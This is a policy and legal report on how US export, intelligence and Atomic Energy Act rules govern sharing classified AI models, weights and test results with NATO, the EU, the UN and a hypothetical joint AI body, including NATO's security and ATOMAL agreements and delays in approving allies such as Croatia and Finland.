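American officials must not give a foreign government or organization the false impression that it will receive classified material. Before they make a proposal that could eventually lead to a release, they need approval from the originating agency's disclosure authority or, if the release would require an exception, from the committee or the department's leaders.

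The DSCU textbook gives a strict version of this rule for weapons. Officials have to work out the highest level of information that the recipient would ultimately need to operate, maintain and train on the weapon. If they don't have authority to release that level, they may not quote a price or release or discuss any information, even if it is sensitive but unclassified.

This could stop a joint AI project at its first meeting. Suppose the United States offers an unclassified set of test questions, and the project's plan calls for sharing Secret model weights in its third year. Because the questions are the first step toward sharing the weights, officials would need authority to release the weights before offering the questions. The same problem arises in treaty negotiations. Before talks begin, a Defense Department component must determine what classified information the agreement will require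 and obtain authority to release it.

Developers often can't predict how sensitive a future model will be. An official might cautiously ask for a high classification level at the start, which makes approval harder, or guess too low and have to stop the project later. It is safer to design a first phase that is useful by itself and to state in writing that the United States has made no commitment to a second. But if everyone involved expects the United States to share the model weights later, a written disclaimer probably wouldn't satisfy the rule.

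### Intelligence needs separate approval

NDP-1 covers military intelligence, with some additional rules. It does not cover national intelligence, which several agencies produce together for the whole government. The National Security Act of 1947 made the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. In 2004 Congress gave that duty to the new Director of National Intelligence, who sets policy for sharing intelligence abroad. The agency that produced a report must still agree before another agency passes it on.

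The military and intelligence disclosure systems have overlapped for decades. In December 1965 the American command in Vietnam asked to share military intelligence regularly with allied forces there. The CIA had collected much of that material, and it argued that the military disclosure committee couldn't waive the intelligence director's rules. Both sides eventually granted exceptions, according to a CIA memo. A model trained on Army engineering data and CIA reports would probably need similar approvals from both systems today.

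Before the United States shares intelligence with the United Nations, section 112 of the National Security Act also requires the President to certify that security procedures are in place, or to waive that requirement in the national security interest. The President can't delegate either decision. The Director of National Intelligence must establish the procedures after consulting the Secretaries of State and Defense, and must work with the UN to make sure they are followed. The President must also report to Congress periodically on the intelligence the UN has received, and within 15 days of learning that someone has leaked any of it.

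Whether section 112 covers secret AI test results may depend on whose model the government tested. The 1992 directive defines intelligence as a product of information "concerning foreign countries or areas". An NSA assessment of a Chinese model would fit that definition, but an assessment of an American company's model might not. The definition comes from the Defense Department rather than section 112, so a careful lawyer would ask the Director of National Intelligence's office before sending either assessment to a UN panel.

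### Delay, over-marking and unauthorized sharing

Most requests go through without much trouble. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office, reports that about 7,000 arms sales cases undergo review each year. One official estimated that more than 70 percent are approved because they continue existing sales. Officials estimated that under 10 percent of requests are delayed early in the process. These usually involve new technology, and the search for a relevant policy or precedent can take up to a year. Requests to release AI models would often face such delays.

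No single office controls the process. Specialized committees review stealth technology, secure communications and other sensitive features, and any of them can block a request. Officials described the system to GAO as "hydra-headed". Staff shortages slow the process. The Navy estimated it was 126 full-time employees short for this work, and six of ten organizations surveyed had missed review deadlines. In 2022, officials finished some reviews for Ukraine in weeks that would normally have taken a year, but they relied on overtime and set other cases aside.

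Over-marking causes another kind of delay. An analyst who marks a report "not releasable to foreign nationals" out of habit forces anyone who later wants to share it to go back to the originator. This is a nuisance for a single report, but a few unnecessary markings could hold up the entire release of a model trained on 100,000 reports. GAO found that committees sometimes discuss a case at a level above the disclosure officer's clearance, so the officer can't find out why the case is stuck or tell the foreign partner.

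Officials can also share too much. In May 2017 President Trump told Russia's foreign minister and ambassador about an Islamic State plot, using intelligence from an ally, reportedly Israel, that had not agreed to let the United States share it. The disclosure was probably lawful because the President has his own authority to disclose such information, but a junior official who did the same could have faced prosecution. A state that contributes secret data to a shared model therefore has to consider that an American President could give the model to someone else.

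### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration ordered faster arms transfers in Executive Order 14268 of April 2025. By May 2026 the Pentagon had finished 26 of the 33 steps in its plan to reform releases and expected to finish the rest by November. Since 2017 officials have updated NDP-1 every quarter to delegate more decisions, which saves about ten working days for each case that no longer needs the committee.

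The reforms specifically cover AI. United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086* (2025), a provision of the annual defense law, gave the Secretary of Defense until mid-June 2026 to produce a framework that includes recommendations for updating NDP-1 for AI. The department has up to a year after submitting the framework to make the first revisions. Congress also wanted an updated directive for the steering group that handles difficult cases. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, an official list under the Pentagon's new name, includes changes from June 2026 but still shows that directive as last revised in 2020, which suggests that at least part of the work was late.

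Two Pentagon offices also divide responsibility for the changes. *DoW Finalizes Arms Transfer Realignment* (Saliman, 2026) reports that the agencies for arms sales and technology security moved from the policy chief to the acquisition chief. But Section 1086 leaves the revision of NDP-1 with the policy chief, so the two offices will have to cooperate on any new rules for AI.

The most useful change would be what the Pentagon calls an anticipatory policy, which sets out, before anyone requests a technology, how officials will review its release to a group of possible recipients. For AI, such a policy could let disclosure officers send Secret test results to NATO while leaving decisions about training code to the committee. Without one, the first officer asked to release a classified model would have no precedent to follow.

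## The security agreement the receiving body must have

A state that promises to protect released material can back the promise with its own police, courts and secrecy laws. An international organization has none of these, and its staff remain citizens of many countries. Its promise therefore depends on the rules its members adopt for it and their willingness to enforce them.

### How the members bind NATO

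NATO's members accepted their present obligations on information security in the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, dated March 6, 1997. They acted for themselves and on NATO's behalf. Article 4 makes the Secretary General responsible for applying the agreement within NATO. An annex extends it to every body under either of two older treaties, one on NATO's civilian staff and one on its military headquarters. If the 32 members set up an AI laboratory under one of those treaties, the 1997 agreement would cover it from the start.

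Under Article 1, members must protect marked classified information that NATO produces or that a member submits to NATO. They must keep it at its original classification level, use it only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty, and get the originator's consent before disclosing it outside the alliance. The same protection applies to classified information that one member gives another "in support of a NATO programme, project, or contract". For example, the agreement would apply if Norway sent sonar recordings directly to an American laboratory training a model for NATO. If the two countries were building a model only for themselves, they would need a separate agreement, which Article 5 allows.

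Because of the limit on purpose, a government that received a general-purpose model through NATO couldn't lawfully pass it to its tax office or use it to help a national software company. The consent rule covers disclosure to outsiders but not circulation among members, so a state that trusts only some of the other 31 members has to restrict distribution before it submits the model.

Each member must also run a national security authority, meet common standards, and clear its own citizens before they see anything at Confidential or above. But the agreement contains no penalties and names no court. If a NATO employee leaks a secret, a national government has to prosecute. If a member is careless, the others' main remedy is to share less with it. A member can leave on one year's notice, though its existing obligations continue.

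The agreement takes effect country by country. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, but the agreement entered into force for Sweden only on August 2, according to Utrikesdepartementet's *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om informationssäkerhet* (2024), the Swedish foreign ministry's official copy. Only parties to the North Atlantic Treaty can join, so a non-member state or a new AI organization cannot sign it.

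### NATO's levels, registries and inspections

The treaty is a few pages long. The working rules are in NATO's security policy, C-M(2002)49, which the North Atlantic Council revised in 2020, and in the directives under it. NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* (2012), for example, is "binding and mandatory" on members, commands and agencies.

NATO has four classification levels:

| NATO level | Expected harm from a leak | US equivalent | Clearance required |
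|---|---|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage to NATO | Top Secret | Yes |
| NATO SECRET | Grave damage | Secret | Yes |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Damage | Confidential | Yes |
| NATO RESTRICTED | Harm to NATO's interests or effectiveness | None | No |

Dylan Brown, an official at the agency that runs NATO's networks, said about 80 percent of administrative and operational work is at the lowest level, according to Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování* (2026).

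Offices called registries log each Secret or Top Secret item when it arrives, when someone takes it and when someone destroys it. They also count their Top Secret holdings every year. If a document goes missing, the log should show who last signed for it. A separate agreement sets even stricter safeguards for atomic information.

The originator keeps control of the classification level after sharing the information. A NATO command that thinks an American test report is classified too highly has to ask the United States to downgrade it. To get a model trained on data from twelve members downgraded, the command might have to ask all twelve.

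The security policy provides for inspections, although the 1997 agreement doesn't mention them. Inspectors from the NATO Office of Security visit member states and NATO's own bodies to check that they meet the standard, so no member has to inspect the other 31 itself. A new organization would probably find these inspections the hardest part of the system to copy quickly.

### How NATO extends the system to outsiders

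NATO makes separate agreements with states and organizations that can't join the 1997 treaty. On November 19, 2026, NATO and Moldova concluded an arrangement to protect the classified information they exchange (NATO, 2026). The signatories were Alexandru Musteața, the head of Moldova's intelligence service, and Galen J. Nace, the director of the NATO Office of Security, according to Timpul's *Aranjamentul SIS–NATO privind informațiile clasificate* (2026), a commentary in the Moldovan press. The arrangement sets common rules for accessing, transmitting and protecting the information, and for investigating security incidents.

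It also puts a 1994 security agreement into practice, 32 years later. *Moldova signs classified information pact with NATO, balancing neutrality* (The Brussels Times, 2026) notes that Moldova is constitutionally neutral. The delay probably owes more to politics than to the difficulty of the paperwork. Moldova has contributed troops to NATO's force in Kosovo since 2014, so a partner can evidently work with the alliance for years before it has the full set of rules.

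The arrangement doesn't entitle Moldova to any particular secret. Timpul notes that operational cooperation requires separate understandings and channels. A partner that wanted a NATO model would still need the originators' consent, including an American release decision if the model contained American secrets.

NATO has made similar agreements with other organizations. Until its 2012 revision, the directive on information security had an appendix on releases to the Western European Union, a defense body that closed in 2011. NATO and the European Union signed a security agreement in 2003. When Cyprus joined the EU the next year, it had no security agreement with NATO, so the EU couldn't pass NATO's classified information to all of its members. The founders of a joint AI project could create the same problem by admitting one new state that has no such agreement.

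NATO also has a lesser instrument, the security assurance, in which a recipient without a full agreement promises in writing to protect what it receives. This might be enough for a single set of test results, but it would be weak protection for model weights, which the recipient could keep using for years.

### The EU–US agreement of 2007

The EU's agreement with the United States is a closer model for a new AI body, because the organization itself is a party. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States* (2007) takes effect on the last signature, with no separate ratification. It defines "the EU" as the Council, its Secretary-General and secretariat, and the Commission. It therefore covers the Commission's AI Office but probably not a research body the EU has set up as a separate legal entity.

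Before sharing can start under a signed agreement, the two sides must draw up a technical arrangement with detailed security standards, and under Article 18 their security authorities must then agree that the recipient can meet those standards. On the American side, these authorities are the Secretaries of State and Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

Some of the agreement's rules would be awkward for AI. American papers normally go to the Council's chief registry officer, who forwards them to the member states and the Commission. An official who wanted only the AI Office to see Secret test results would have to use an exception for named recipients. The agreement also provides for electronic transmission only up to the Confidential level, so someone might have to carry Secret weights to Brussels on a drive unless the technical arrangement offers another route.

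Other provisions would suit a joint AI project. The recipient must protect trade secrets, which would reassure a company whose model the government wanted to share. It needs the giver's written consent before passing anything to a contractor, which would include a cloud provider. It also needs that consent to declassify a document, even if the document's marked declassification date has passed.

The agreement is weaker on enforcement. Each side's inspectors "may be permitted" to visit the other after consultation, so neither side has a right to enter. The parties can settle disputes only by talking to each other. Either can withdraw on 90 days' notice. It must then keep protecting the material it has received, and the two sides must consult immediately on what to do with it.

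Such agreements are fairly common. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists 17 countries that have one with the EU, including Russia. A security agreement makes sharing possible, but it is poor evidence that anyone intends to share.

The parties can also supplement an existing agreement to cover a particular project. A 2024 text from the Council of the European Union on the launch of Galileo navigation satellites builds on the 2007 agreement and its security arrangement. It cites Article 19 of the 2007 agreement, which allows further agreements if they are compatible with it. The United States and the EU could presumably do the same for a joint AI project without renegotiating that agreement.

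### Why rules for documents fit data and weights badly

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's work on new military technology, told journalists in Brussels on November 25, 2026, that AI could help the allies' weapons systems communicate with one another. He said the alliance already had the technology but could not share classified data on a large scale, according to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*. He also called keeping secrets in a commercial cloud a major problem.

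The 1997 agreement defines a document as recorded information in any physical form, with examples ranging from carbon copies and ink ribbons to removable computer storage, so it clearly covers a drive full of model weights. However, the procedures assume that people handle documents one at a time.

The difficulty is clearest with registries. A clerk can log a drive, but every time engineers run a large model they load copies of its weights onto many chips, and nobody could sign for each copy. A registry's annual count is also a poor way to detect the theft of weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, whereas a stolen paper file is usually missing from the shelf. The EU–US agreement requires the recipient to report a loss when it discovers one, but the recipient might never discover that weights were copied.

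Marking is also difficult, because the 1997 agreement protects only information "marked as such". An analyst can mark a report after writing it, but a model that produces thousands of answers an hour needs software to label each one, and that software has to determine which sources influenced the answer. NATO has prepared standards for labeling data, according to Computertrends, but a label on a training file isn't preserved in the weights of a model trained on it.

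Withdrawal is harder still, because when a state leaves a project, the others can return or destroy its documents but can't easily remove its data from a model they have already trained. They would have to keep using a model that contains the former partner's secrets or train a new one. Before training begins, a project agreement ought to settle which they will do.

NATO officials have noticed that the rules are out of date. Major General Paul Lynch, the alliance's deputy intelligence chief, said in May 2026 that members were sharing even commercially produced intelligence through exceptions and workarounds, according to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026). He called for new classification guides, contract terms and release rules. With AI, he said, the allies also have to ask whose model they are using and what data its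 developers trained it on. Lynch wants a single alliance-wide model, which would make these questions harder to avoid.

Vandier said an ally doesn't always need to hand over its whole "library", because AI can select the useful information and mask the rest, according to an AFP report carried by Boursorama, *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*. This would help a commander locate an enemy ship, but it would help much less with training a model, which often depends on the raw data. Link 16, NATO's older data link, already has this limitation. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal* explains that a radar on that network shares only confirmed targets and discards faint echoes, although echoes from several radars together might reveal an aircraft that none of them could identify alone.

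Commercial clouds raise a separate question of who controls the computers. Brown said NATO's current policy allows Restricted work in a commercial cloud but not Secret work. *Testing NATO Tech* (2025), from Vandier's command, NATO Allied Command Transformation, describes a plan to move all of NATO's networks, including the classified ones, to cloud technology. The policy and the plan are compatible if NATO runs the cloud itself. Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract to supply a system for classified work at NATO's joint training and analysis center with Ukraine. The system has no connection to the internet, and the company says the data will stay under NATO's direct control. Brown's remarks suggest that this security means slower access to new models and less computing power than a public cloud offers.

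National laws can also prevent states from pooling data. RUSI's *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO* reports that some require data to stay in a particular territory even when encrypted. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* recommends a shared cloud in which each ally still owns its data and controls who receives it. That is sensible for intelligence files, but a model trained on every ally's files would still mix their secrets.

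### What a new AI body would need

From these precedents, a new organization would need at least six things before the United States could reasonably send it classified models or research:

1. Legal capacity to sign. The founding treaty should let the body make a security agreement in its own name, as the EU did. Otherwise the founders would have to bind it through a treaty among themselves, as NATO's members did, and wait for each of them to ratify. Either way, the text should state which offices and laboratories it covers.
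2. A security office. Other governments need one place to send material and report leaks. The office should be able to stop an experiment or cut off a senior scientist's access, and so it shouldn't report to the head of research.
3. National clearances. Each founder would vet its own citizens to a common standard. The body should count how many of its engineers could realistically get a clearance before it promises to do Secret work.
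4. Accredited sites and computers. Accreditation is a formal finding that a building or computer system is fit to hold secrets up to a certain level. For AI it has to cover the data center where the model runs, including any contractor's staff who can reach the machines.
5. A right of inspection. The wording in the EU–US agreement is too soft for weights. Inspectors should be able to arrive at short notice, read the access logs and test whether someone could copy the weights out of the building.
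6. A rule on staff from states outside the arrangement. AI laboratories recruit from all over the world, and some of the best candidates will come from countries that have no security agreement with the founders.

The sixth could cause the most trouble in practice, because staff rely on their own governments for vetting. If Britain, France and the United States founded a laboratory, an Indian engineer there would have no founder government to vet them, and the three might not accept an Indian clearance. They could negotiate an agreement with India, but that might take years. They could also divide the laboratory into a classified part for their own citizens and an open part for everyone else. The division would have to apply to the computers as well as the offices, because an engineer who can't enter the secure building might still be able to reach the model weights over the network.

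## The extra approvals for nuclear weapons information

Sharing Restricted Data, the nuclear information that is secret by statute, requires more than the approved release and security agreement that are enough for ordinary secrets. The Atomic Energy Act limits who may receive it and for what purposes, and Congress must have time to object before the information is shared. These rules would apply to an AI model if the agency that built it had trained it on Restricted Data such as warhead design files.

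### Why the President can't approve it alone

Section 141 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, bans exchanges of Restricted Data with other nations, except under section 144, until an international arrangement has established effective and enforceable safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy. Congress wrote an early version of that condition in 1946, when international control of the bomb still seemed possible. Presidents continue to treat the ban as binding.

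Presidents since Eisenhower have followed the Atomic Energy Act's procedure for NATO rather than test whether they could ignore it. A President who wanted to ignore it could cite *Egan*, in which the Supreme Court took a broad view of presidential power over secrets. But the Court allowed for cases in which Congress has specifically provided otherwise, and few statutes are more specific than the Act.

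The executive branch can declassify Restricted Data without asking Congress. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense Departments must agree, and the President settles any dispute. Declassification is a poor way to help an ally, because it opens the data to everyone. But before training a model, an agency could declassify a few harmless files that would otherwise make the whole model Restricted Data.

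### How Congress loosened the ban

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data. The act barred exchanges with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that safeguards were in place. It didn't explicitly address data on the use of atomic weapons, so officials were unsure of their authority and left all Restricted Data out of their military exchanges, even with Britain and Canada.

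In 1951 the United States needed to exchange information with Canada on processing nuclear raw materials. Congress amended the Act to permit exchanges on reactors and the production of fissionable material, but it completely banned sharing weapon designs. Each exchange required:

- the unanimous judgment of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear program;
- a recommendation from the National Security Council;
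- a written determination by the President;
- a 30-day wait while a congressional committee considered it.

By the end of 1953 the government had used this procedure twice.

In *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*, Lay (1953) circulated a study of what the law meant for NATO. Allied commanders received only planning assumptions, such as a standard yield of 20 kilotons for every weapon. That figure was unrealistic, according to the study, because the stockpile ranged from small weapons to very large ones. Only American members of the allied headquarters could see Restricted Data. Officials had full discretion over sharing other military secrets.

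An agency could similarly train a NATO planning AI model on invented yields. If those yields revealed nothing about real weapons, the Act wouldn't apply. But the model's advice could be wrong for the weapons NATO would actually use, much the same problem officials had with the 20-kiloton figure.

The council wanted allies to be able to plan their own defense. It also assumed that the rate of leakage to the Soviet Union "would be very high", so its new policy ruled out sharing detailed weapon designs. Congress took roughly the same approach in the 1954 Act, which let the Defense Department give allies and regional defense organizations data for military planning, but not important information about the design of a weapon's nuclear components. Eisenhower submitted the first agreement with NATO under the new law in his *Letter to the Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1955).

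In December 1957, NATO's leaders decided to establish stocks of nuclear warheads for the alliance's defense, and allied forces needed to learn how to use them. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958 to make this cooperation possible, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation with Italy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1961), the record of a congressional hearing. The amendments allowed the Defense Department to share design information and data for compatible delivery systems. They also allowed exchanges with countries that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, a provision that mainly helped Britain.

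The last major change came in 1994, when Congress permitted sharing for arms control purposes, such as verifying a treaty. The same law repealed a two-year-old provision that would have let the President publish stockpile data if the former Soviet republics agreed to do the same.

### Who may receive Restricted Data

The U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* reproduces Section 144 in full. The section now has four paragraphs that permit sharing and a fifth about which agencies may share. The Energy Department now has the Atomic Energy Commission's role in the table below.

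| Paragraph | Permitted receiver | Permitted purpose or subject | Deciding department |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Another nation | Civilian reactors, nuclear materials, health and safety, other peaceful uses and related research; no weapon design | Energy |
| (b) | Another nation, or a regional defense organization to which the United States is a party | Defense plans; training in the use of and defense against atomic weapons; assessing enemies; compatible delivery systems | Defense, with Energy's help |
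| (c) | Another nation; for weapons data, one that has made substantial progress on its own weapons | Improving that nation's weapons; military reactors | Energy, with Defense's help |
| (d) | Another nation | Controlling and accounting for weapons and their materials; verifying a treaty; setting classification standards | Energy for Restricted Data; Defense for Formerly Restricted Data; each with the other's help |
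| (e) | Any receiver with an agreement under (a) to (d) | Whatever that agreement allows | Any US agency the President authorizes |

Only paragraph (b) mentions an organization, which must be a regional defense organization. NATO clearly qualifies. The UN isn't regional, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, is neither regional nor a defense organization. The Act also requires the receiver to be making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security". A new AI research laboratory would struggle to show that it was doing so, even if its founders called it a regional defense organization.

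An eligible organization can still receive only the data "necessary" for one of the four military purposes. A model that helps NATO planners estimate the effects of a nuclear strike could meet this test. A general scientific model that happened to learn weapon physics from a national laboratory's archive probably couldn't, even if NATO found it useful for other work.

The word "necessary" is also hard to apply to model weights, because an official can't remove weapon designs from a trained model the way they could remove pages from a report. The sensible solution is to train a separate model for NATO on only the files needed for its purpose.

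Paragraph (d) would matter if states ever agreed to limit AI in nuclear forces. Suppose a treaty required a human decision before any nuclear launch, and inspectors needed Restricted Data to check that a missile system complied. The United States could share the data with another treaty member's government, but the paragraph wouldn't allow sharing with an international inspectorate. The United States would need a separate agreement for cooperation with each state that supplied inspectors. Those inspectors would have trouble writing a joint report, because their governments would have promised not to pass on the data without American consent.

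Paragraph (b) had covered organizations for 40 years when Congress added paragraph (d) in 1994, so the drafters had suitable wording available and didn't use it. Congress was mainly concerned with Russia and other former Soviet states at the time and may not have considered international inspectorates, but a court would probably still give weight to the omission. If a future AI treaty needs an inspectorate with access to nuclear secrets, the clearest solution is for Congress to add international organizations to paragraph (d).

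### Formerly Restricted Data needs an agreement too

Before 1954 the Commission had to keep nuclear information as Restricted Data or declassify it entirely. Section 142(d) created a middle category called Formerly Restricted Data. It covers information about the military use of weapons, if ordinary security can protect that information. American forces can handle it much like other defense secrets.

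This doesn't make the information much easier to send abroad. While it remains defense information, officials may not transmit it or make it available to any nation or regional defense organization without an agreement for cooperation under paragraph (b) or (d). A model trained on the locations and readiness of nuclear weapons may therefore need an agreement that has gone through Congress, even if it contains no Restricted Data. A disclosure officer who checked only for Restricted Data would miss this requirement.

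The Act bans making the information "available to any nation", and putting it in UN files would probably make it available to many. An official might argue that the Act still allows a transfer to the UN, but the argument is weak. It relies on a very literal reading of section 142(d), which mentions no organizations other than regional defense organizations.

The rules for sharing intelligence about other countries' nuclear programs are less strict. Under section 142(e), the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly remove such information from Restricted Data when intelligence work requires the removal and ordinary security can protect the information. That paragraph doesn't require an agreement for cooperation. A model trained to detect secret enrichment plants could therefore be easier to share than one trained on information about American weapons, although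 it would still need the usual approvals for sharing intelligence.

### Two possible ways around section 144

Section 121 seems at first to offer a much wider route. Under its U.S. Code text, *Effect of international arrangements*, any provision of the Act has no force to the extent that it conflicts with an international arrangement made after August 30, 1954. If the United States joined an arrangement that required it to give Restricted Data to an AI inspectorate, any conflicting limits in section 144 would not apply.

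But the President can't create such an arrangement alone. The Act defines an international arrangement as a treaty in force or an international agreement that Congress has approved, and it excludes agreements for cooperation. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and an international agreement needs the approval of both houses. Either is harder to obtain than an ordinary agreement for cooperation, which can take effect if Congress does nothing.

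The treaty would also have to conflict with the Act. A promise to cooperate "in accordance with national law" wouldn't conflict, because the United States could keep the promise and still obey section 144. A general duty to share scientific information wouldn't be a safe basis for sharing weapons data either. The drafters would have to state that the organization will receive Restricted Data, and senators would notice that provision. The North Atlantic Treaty doesn't help, because it dates from 1949, before the Act.

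Section 122 requires officials to give "maximum effect" to the policies in such arrangements. This could help settle a close question about what section 144 means, but it doesn't add anyone to the list of recipients.

Section 124 lets the President cooperate with a group of nations, as a joint project might require, but only on nonmilitary uses of atomic energy. The President must make an international arrangement with the group and then an agreement for cooperation under section 123. Even then, the group can receive only the civilian data in paragraph (a), which excludes weapon design.

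Section 124 might help a joint laboratory that used AI to design power reactors, although much of what the laboratory needed would already be public. Of the two sections, only section 121 could work for an organization that wanted a model trained on weapons data, and it requires the Senate or both houses of Congress to approve the arrangement.

### The steps in section 123

Section 144 says who may receive the data, and section 123 says how the United States makes the necessary agreement. For a military agreement such as NATO's, there are five steps:

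1. Officials prepare a text that states the nature, scope, terms and duration of the cooperation. The receiver must guarantee that it won't transfer Restricted Data to unauthorized people or outside its jurisdiction without American consent.
2. The Secretary of Defense sends the text to the President if that department will carry out the agreement. Otherwise the Secretary of Energy does. Other agencies give their views.
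3. The President approves the agreement and determines in writing that it will promote the common defense and security and will not be an "unreasonable risk" to them.
4. The President submits the agreement and the determination to Congress, where the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses receive them.
5. Congress has 60 days of continuous session to object. The agreement can take effect after that unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against it.

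The third step may be difficult for AI, because the risk from a model depends partly on what someone could get it to produce with its filters removed. Officials would also have to decide whether the agreement should cover later versions, which might be far more capable.

Congress's power to object became weaker in 1985. Before then, the two houses could block an agreement by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the President's signature. They now need a joint resolution, which the President can veto. A President who had just approved an agreement would presumably veto the resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of both houses. The procedure still matters because it forces the administration to defend its choice and gives the committees time to ask questions.

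The count of days of continuous session leaves out any day on which either house is away because of an adjournment of more than three days to a set date. The count restarts if Congress ends a session by adjourning without setting a date to return. An administration that submits an agreement in the autumn of an election year could therefore wait well into the next year.

Civilian agreements take longer. The State Department leads the negotiations and must assess in writing whether the agreement could help nuclear weapons spread. The President must also consult the foreign affairs committees for 30 days, which brings the total to 90 days. AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026) reports that the Saudi agreement reached Congress in August 2026, about a month after the two governments signed it. Unusually, its entire text was classified. So secrecy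 wouldn't prevent Congress from reviewing the nuclear provisions of a joint AI project.

Approval doesn't oblige the United States to share anything, because these agreements authorize cooperation but do not guarantee it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The day after the Saudi agreement was signed, President Trump said it would not go ahead unless Saudi Arabia normalized relations with Israel.

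Once an agreement is in force, individual releases are simpler. Orders issued by Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy let the Energy and Defense Departments jointly decide what data an agreement allows the government to send. The CIA and the State Department may also share data under certain agreements. A joint project with a broad enough agreement wouldn't need to return to Congress for each new model, so it would make sense to start seeking the agreement before the first model is ready.

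### Croatia's wait

NATO membership doesn't by itself entitle a country to American atomic information. The country must also become a party to NATO's atomic information agreement, and the United States must complete the section 123 procedure for that country. In a memorandum printed in the White House's *Text of Agreement Between Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Cooperation* (2013), the Secretary of Defense explained that the agreement has no clause for new members to join. The Defense Department therefore treats each new member's signature as, in effect, a new bilateral agreement with the United States that must go to Congress.

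According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for co-operation*, Croatia signed on April 16, 2010, and became bound on January 20, 2011. The Defense Secretary didn't recommend approval until August 12, 2013. President Obama made his determination on September 18, and the House referred it to committee the next day, almost two years and eight months after the agreement became binding on Croatia.

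The 60-day period couldn't have ended before mid-November 2013, even if neither house had taken a long break. But it was a small part of the delay, because the executive branch had taken more than two and a half years to send Congress an agreement that other allies had used since 1965. The President didn't even need to authorize an American signature, because the United States had signed in 1964.

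Croatia's wait wasn't unusual. The table shows how long some allies have waited between becoming bound by the agreement and the next recorded American step.

| Country | Became bound | American step | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | December 1999 | Sent to Congress, August 2003 | 3 years 8 months |
| Estonia | October 2005 | Sent to Congress, January 2009 | 3 years 3 months |
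| Bulgaria | March 2006 | Sent to Congress, January 2009 | 2 years 10 months |
| Croatia | January 2011 | Sent to Congress, September 2013 | 2 years 8 months |
| Finland | June 2024 | President's approval, August 2026 | 2 years 2 months |

Officials often handle several countries together, which may explain some of the waiting. *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Agreement Between the Parties* (Bush, 2003) submitted the agreement for the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Spain, which had been a NATO member since 1982. *Message to the Congress Transmitting Provision of Atomic Information* (Bush, 2009), sent eleven days before Bush left office, covered seven more countries. Albania became bound six weeks after Croatia, but the 2013 submission didn't include it.

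The process can go faster, as it did for a separate military agreement with Italy. The Defense Secretary and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission recommended the agreement in August 1960. The President approved it in November, the two governments signed it in December, and Congress had it by January 17, 1961, less than five months after the recommendation. A State Department official told the Joint Committee that delay could make allies doubt America's attitude toward NATO.

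In a joint AI project, a wait like Croatia's could mean that a model was obsolete before a new member was allowed to use it. Founders who expect to share Restricted Data should ask the United States to begin its internal review when a country signs, without waiting for several more countries to sign.

### Finland and Sweden

Finland promised during its accession talks to join the atomic information agreement within a year of entering NATO, according to a government bill before the Finnish Parliament. Finland entered NATO in April 2023, signed the agreement in March 2024 and became bound by it that June.

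President Trump approved sharing atomic information with Finland and Sweden on August 21, 2026. The White House's *Presidential Determination on Provision of Atomic Information to Finland and Sweden* (2026) contains the required finding that the cooperation would not pose an unreasonable risk. It authorizes the Pentagon to cooperate with the two countries only "upon satisfaction of the requirements of section 123", so further steps remained after the President signed.

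The 60 days begin when Congress receives the agreement. Even if Congress had received it on the day of the determination, the count would have excluded the rest of the summer recess and any long break before the November elections. If the count isn't complete when the current Congress adjourns for the last time, it will start again with the new Congress in January 2027.

Until the period ends, American officials can't lawfully give either country US atomic information under the agreement. If NATO headquarters had a model trained on Restricted Data, Finnish and Swedish officers could not use it, even with the highest NATO clearance. The ban would cover the model's weights and any answers that contained the protected data. NATO would need to control access by nationality as well as by clearance, and to stop the officers' colleagues from pasting protected answers into documents the whole office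 could read.

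## How NATO's 1964 atomic information agreement works

The agreement that Finland and Sweden are waiting to use is the fullest public example of a state sharing its most closely guarded secrets with an international organization. Officials call it the ATOMAL agreement, after the word NATO adds to the markings on documents containing American atomic information. It has twelve short articles and two annexes. One annex lists the information the United States may share, and the other sets out how recipients must protect it.

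NATO kept both annexes classified for more than thirty years. The North Atlantic Council declassified the security annex in 1998 and the technical annex in 2000, according to the copy the White House sent to Congress in 2013. The Dutch government's treaty gazette, the Tractatenblad, printed both in 2020 under the title *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag*.

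### What changed between 1955 and 1964

Under the first agreement, signed in June 1955, the United States could give atomic information only to NATO itself, including its civil and military agencies and commands. A Belgian officer at a NATO headquarters could read a document if his NATO duties required it, but the agreement did not authorize the United States to send the same document to the Belgian defense ministry.

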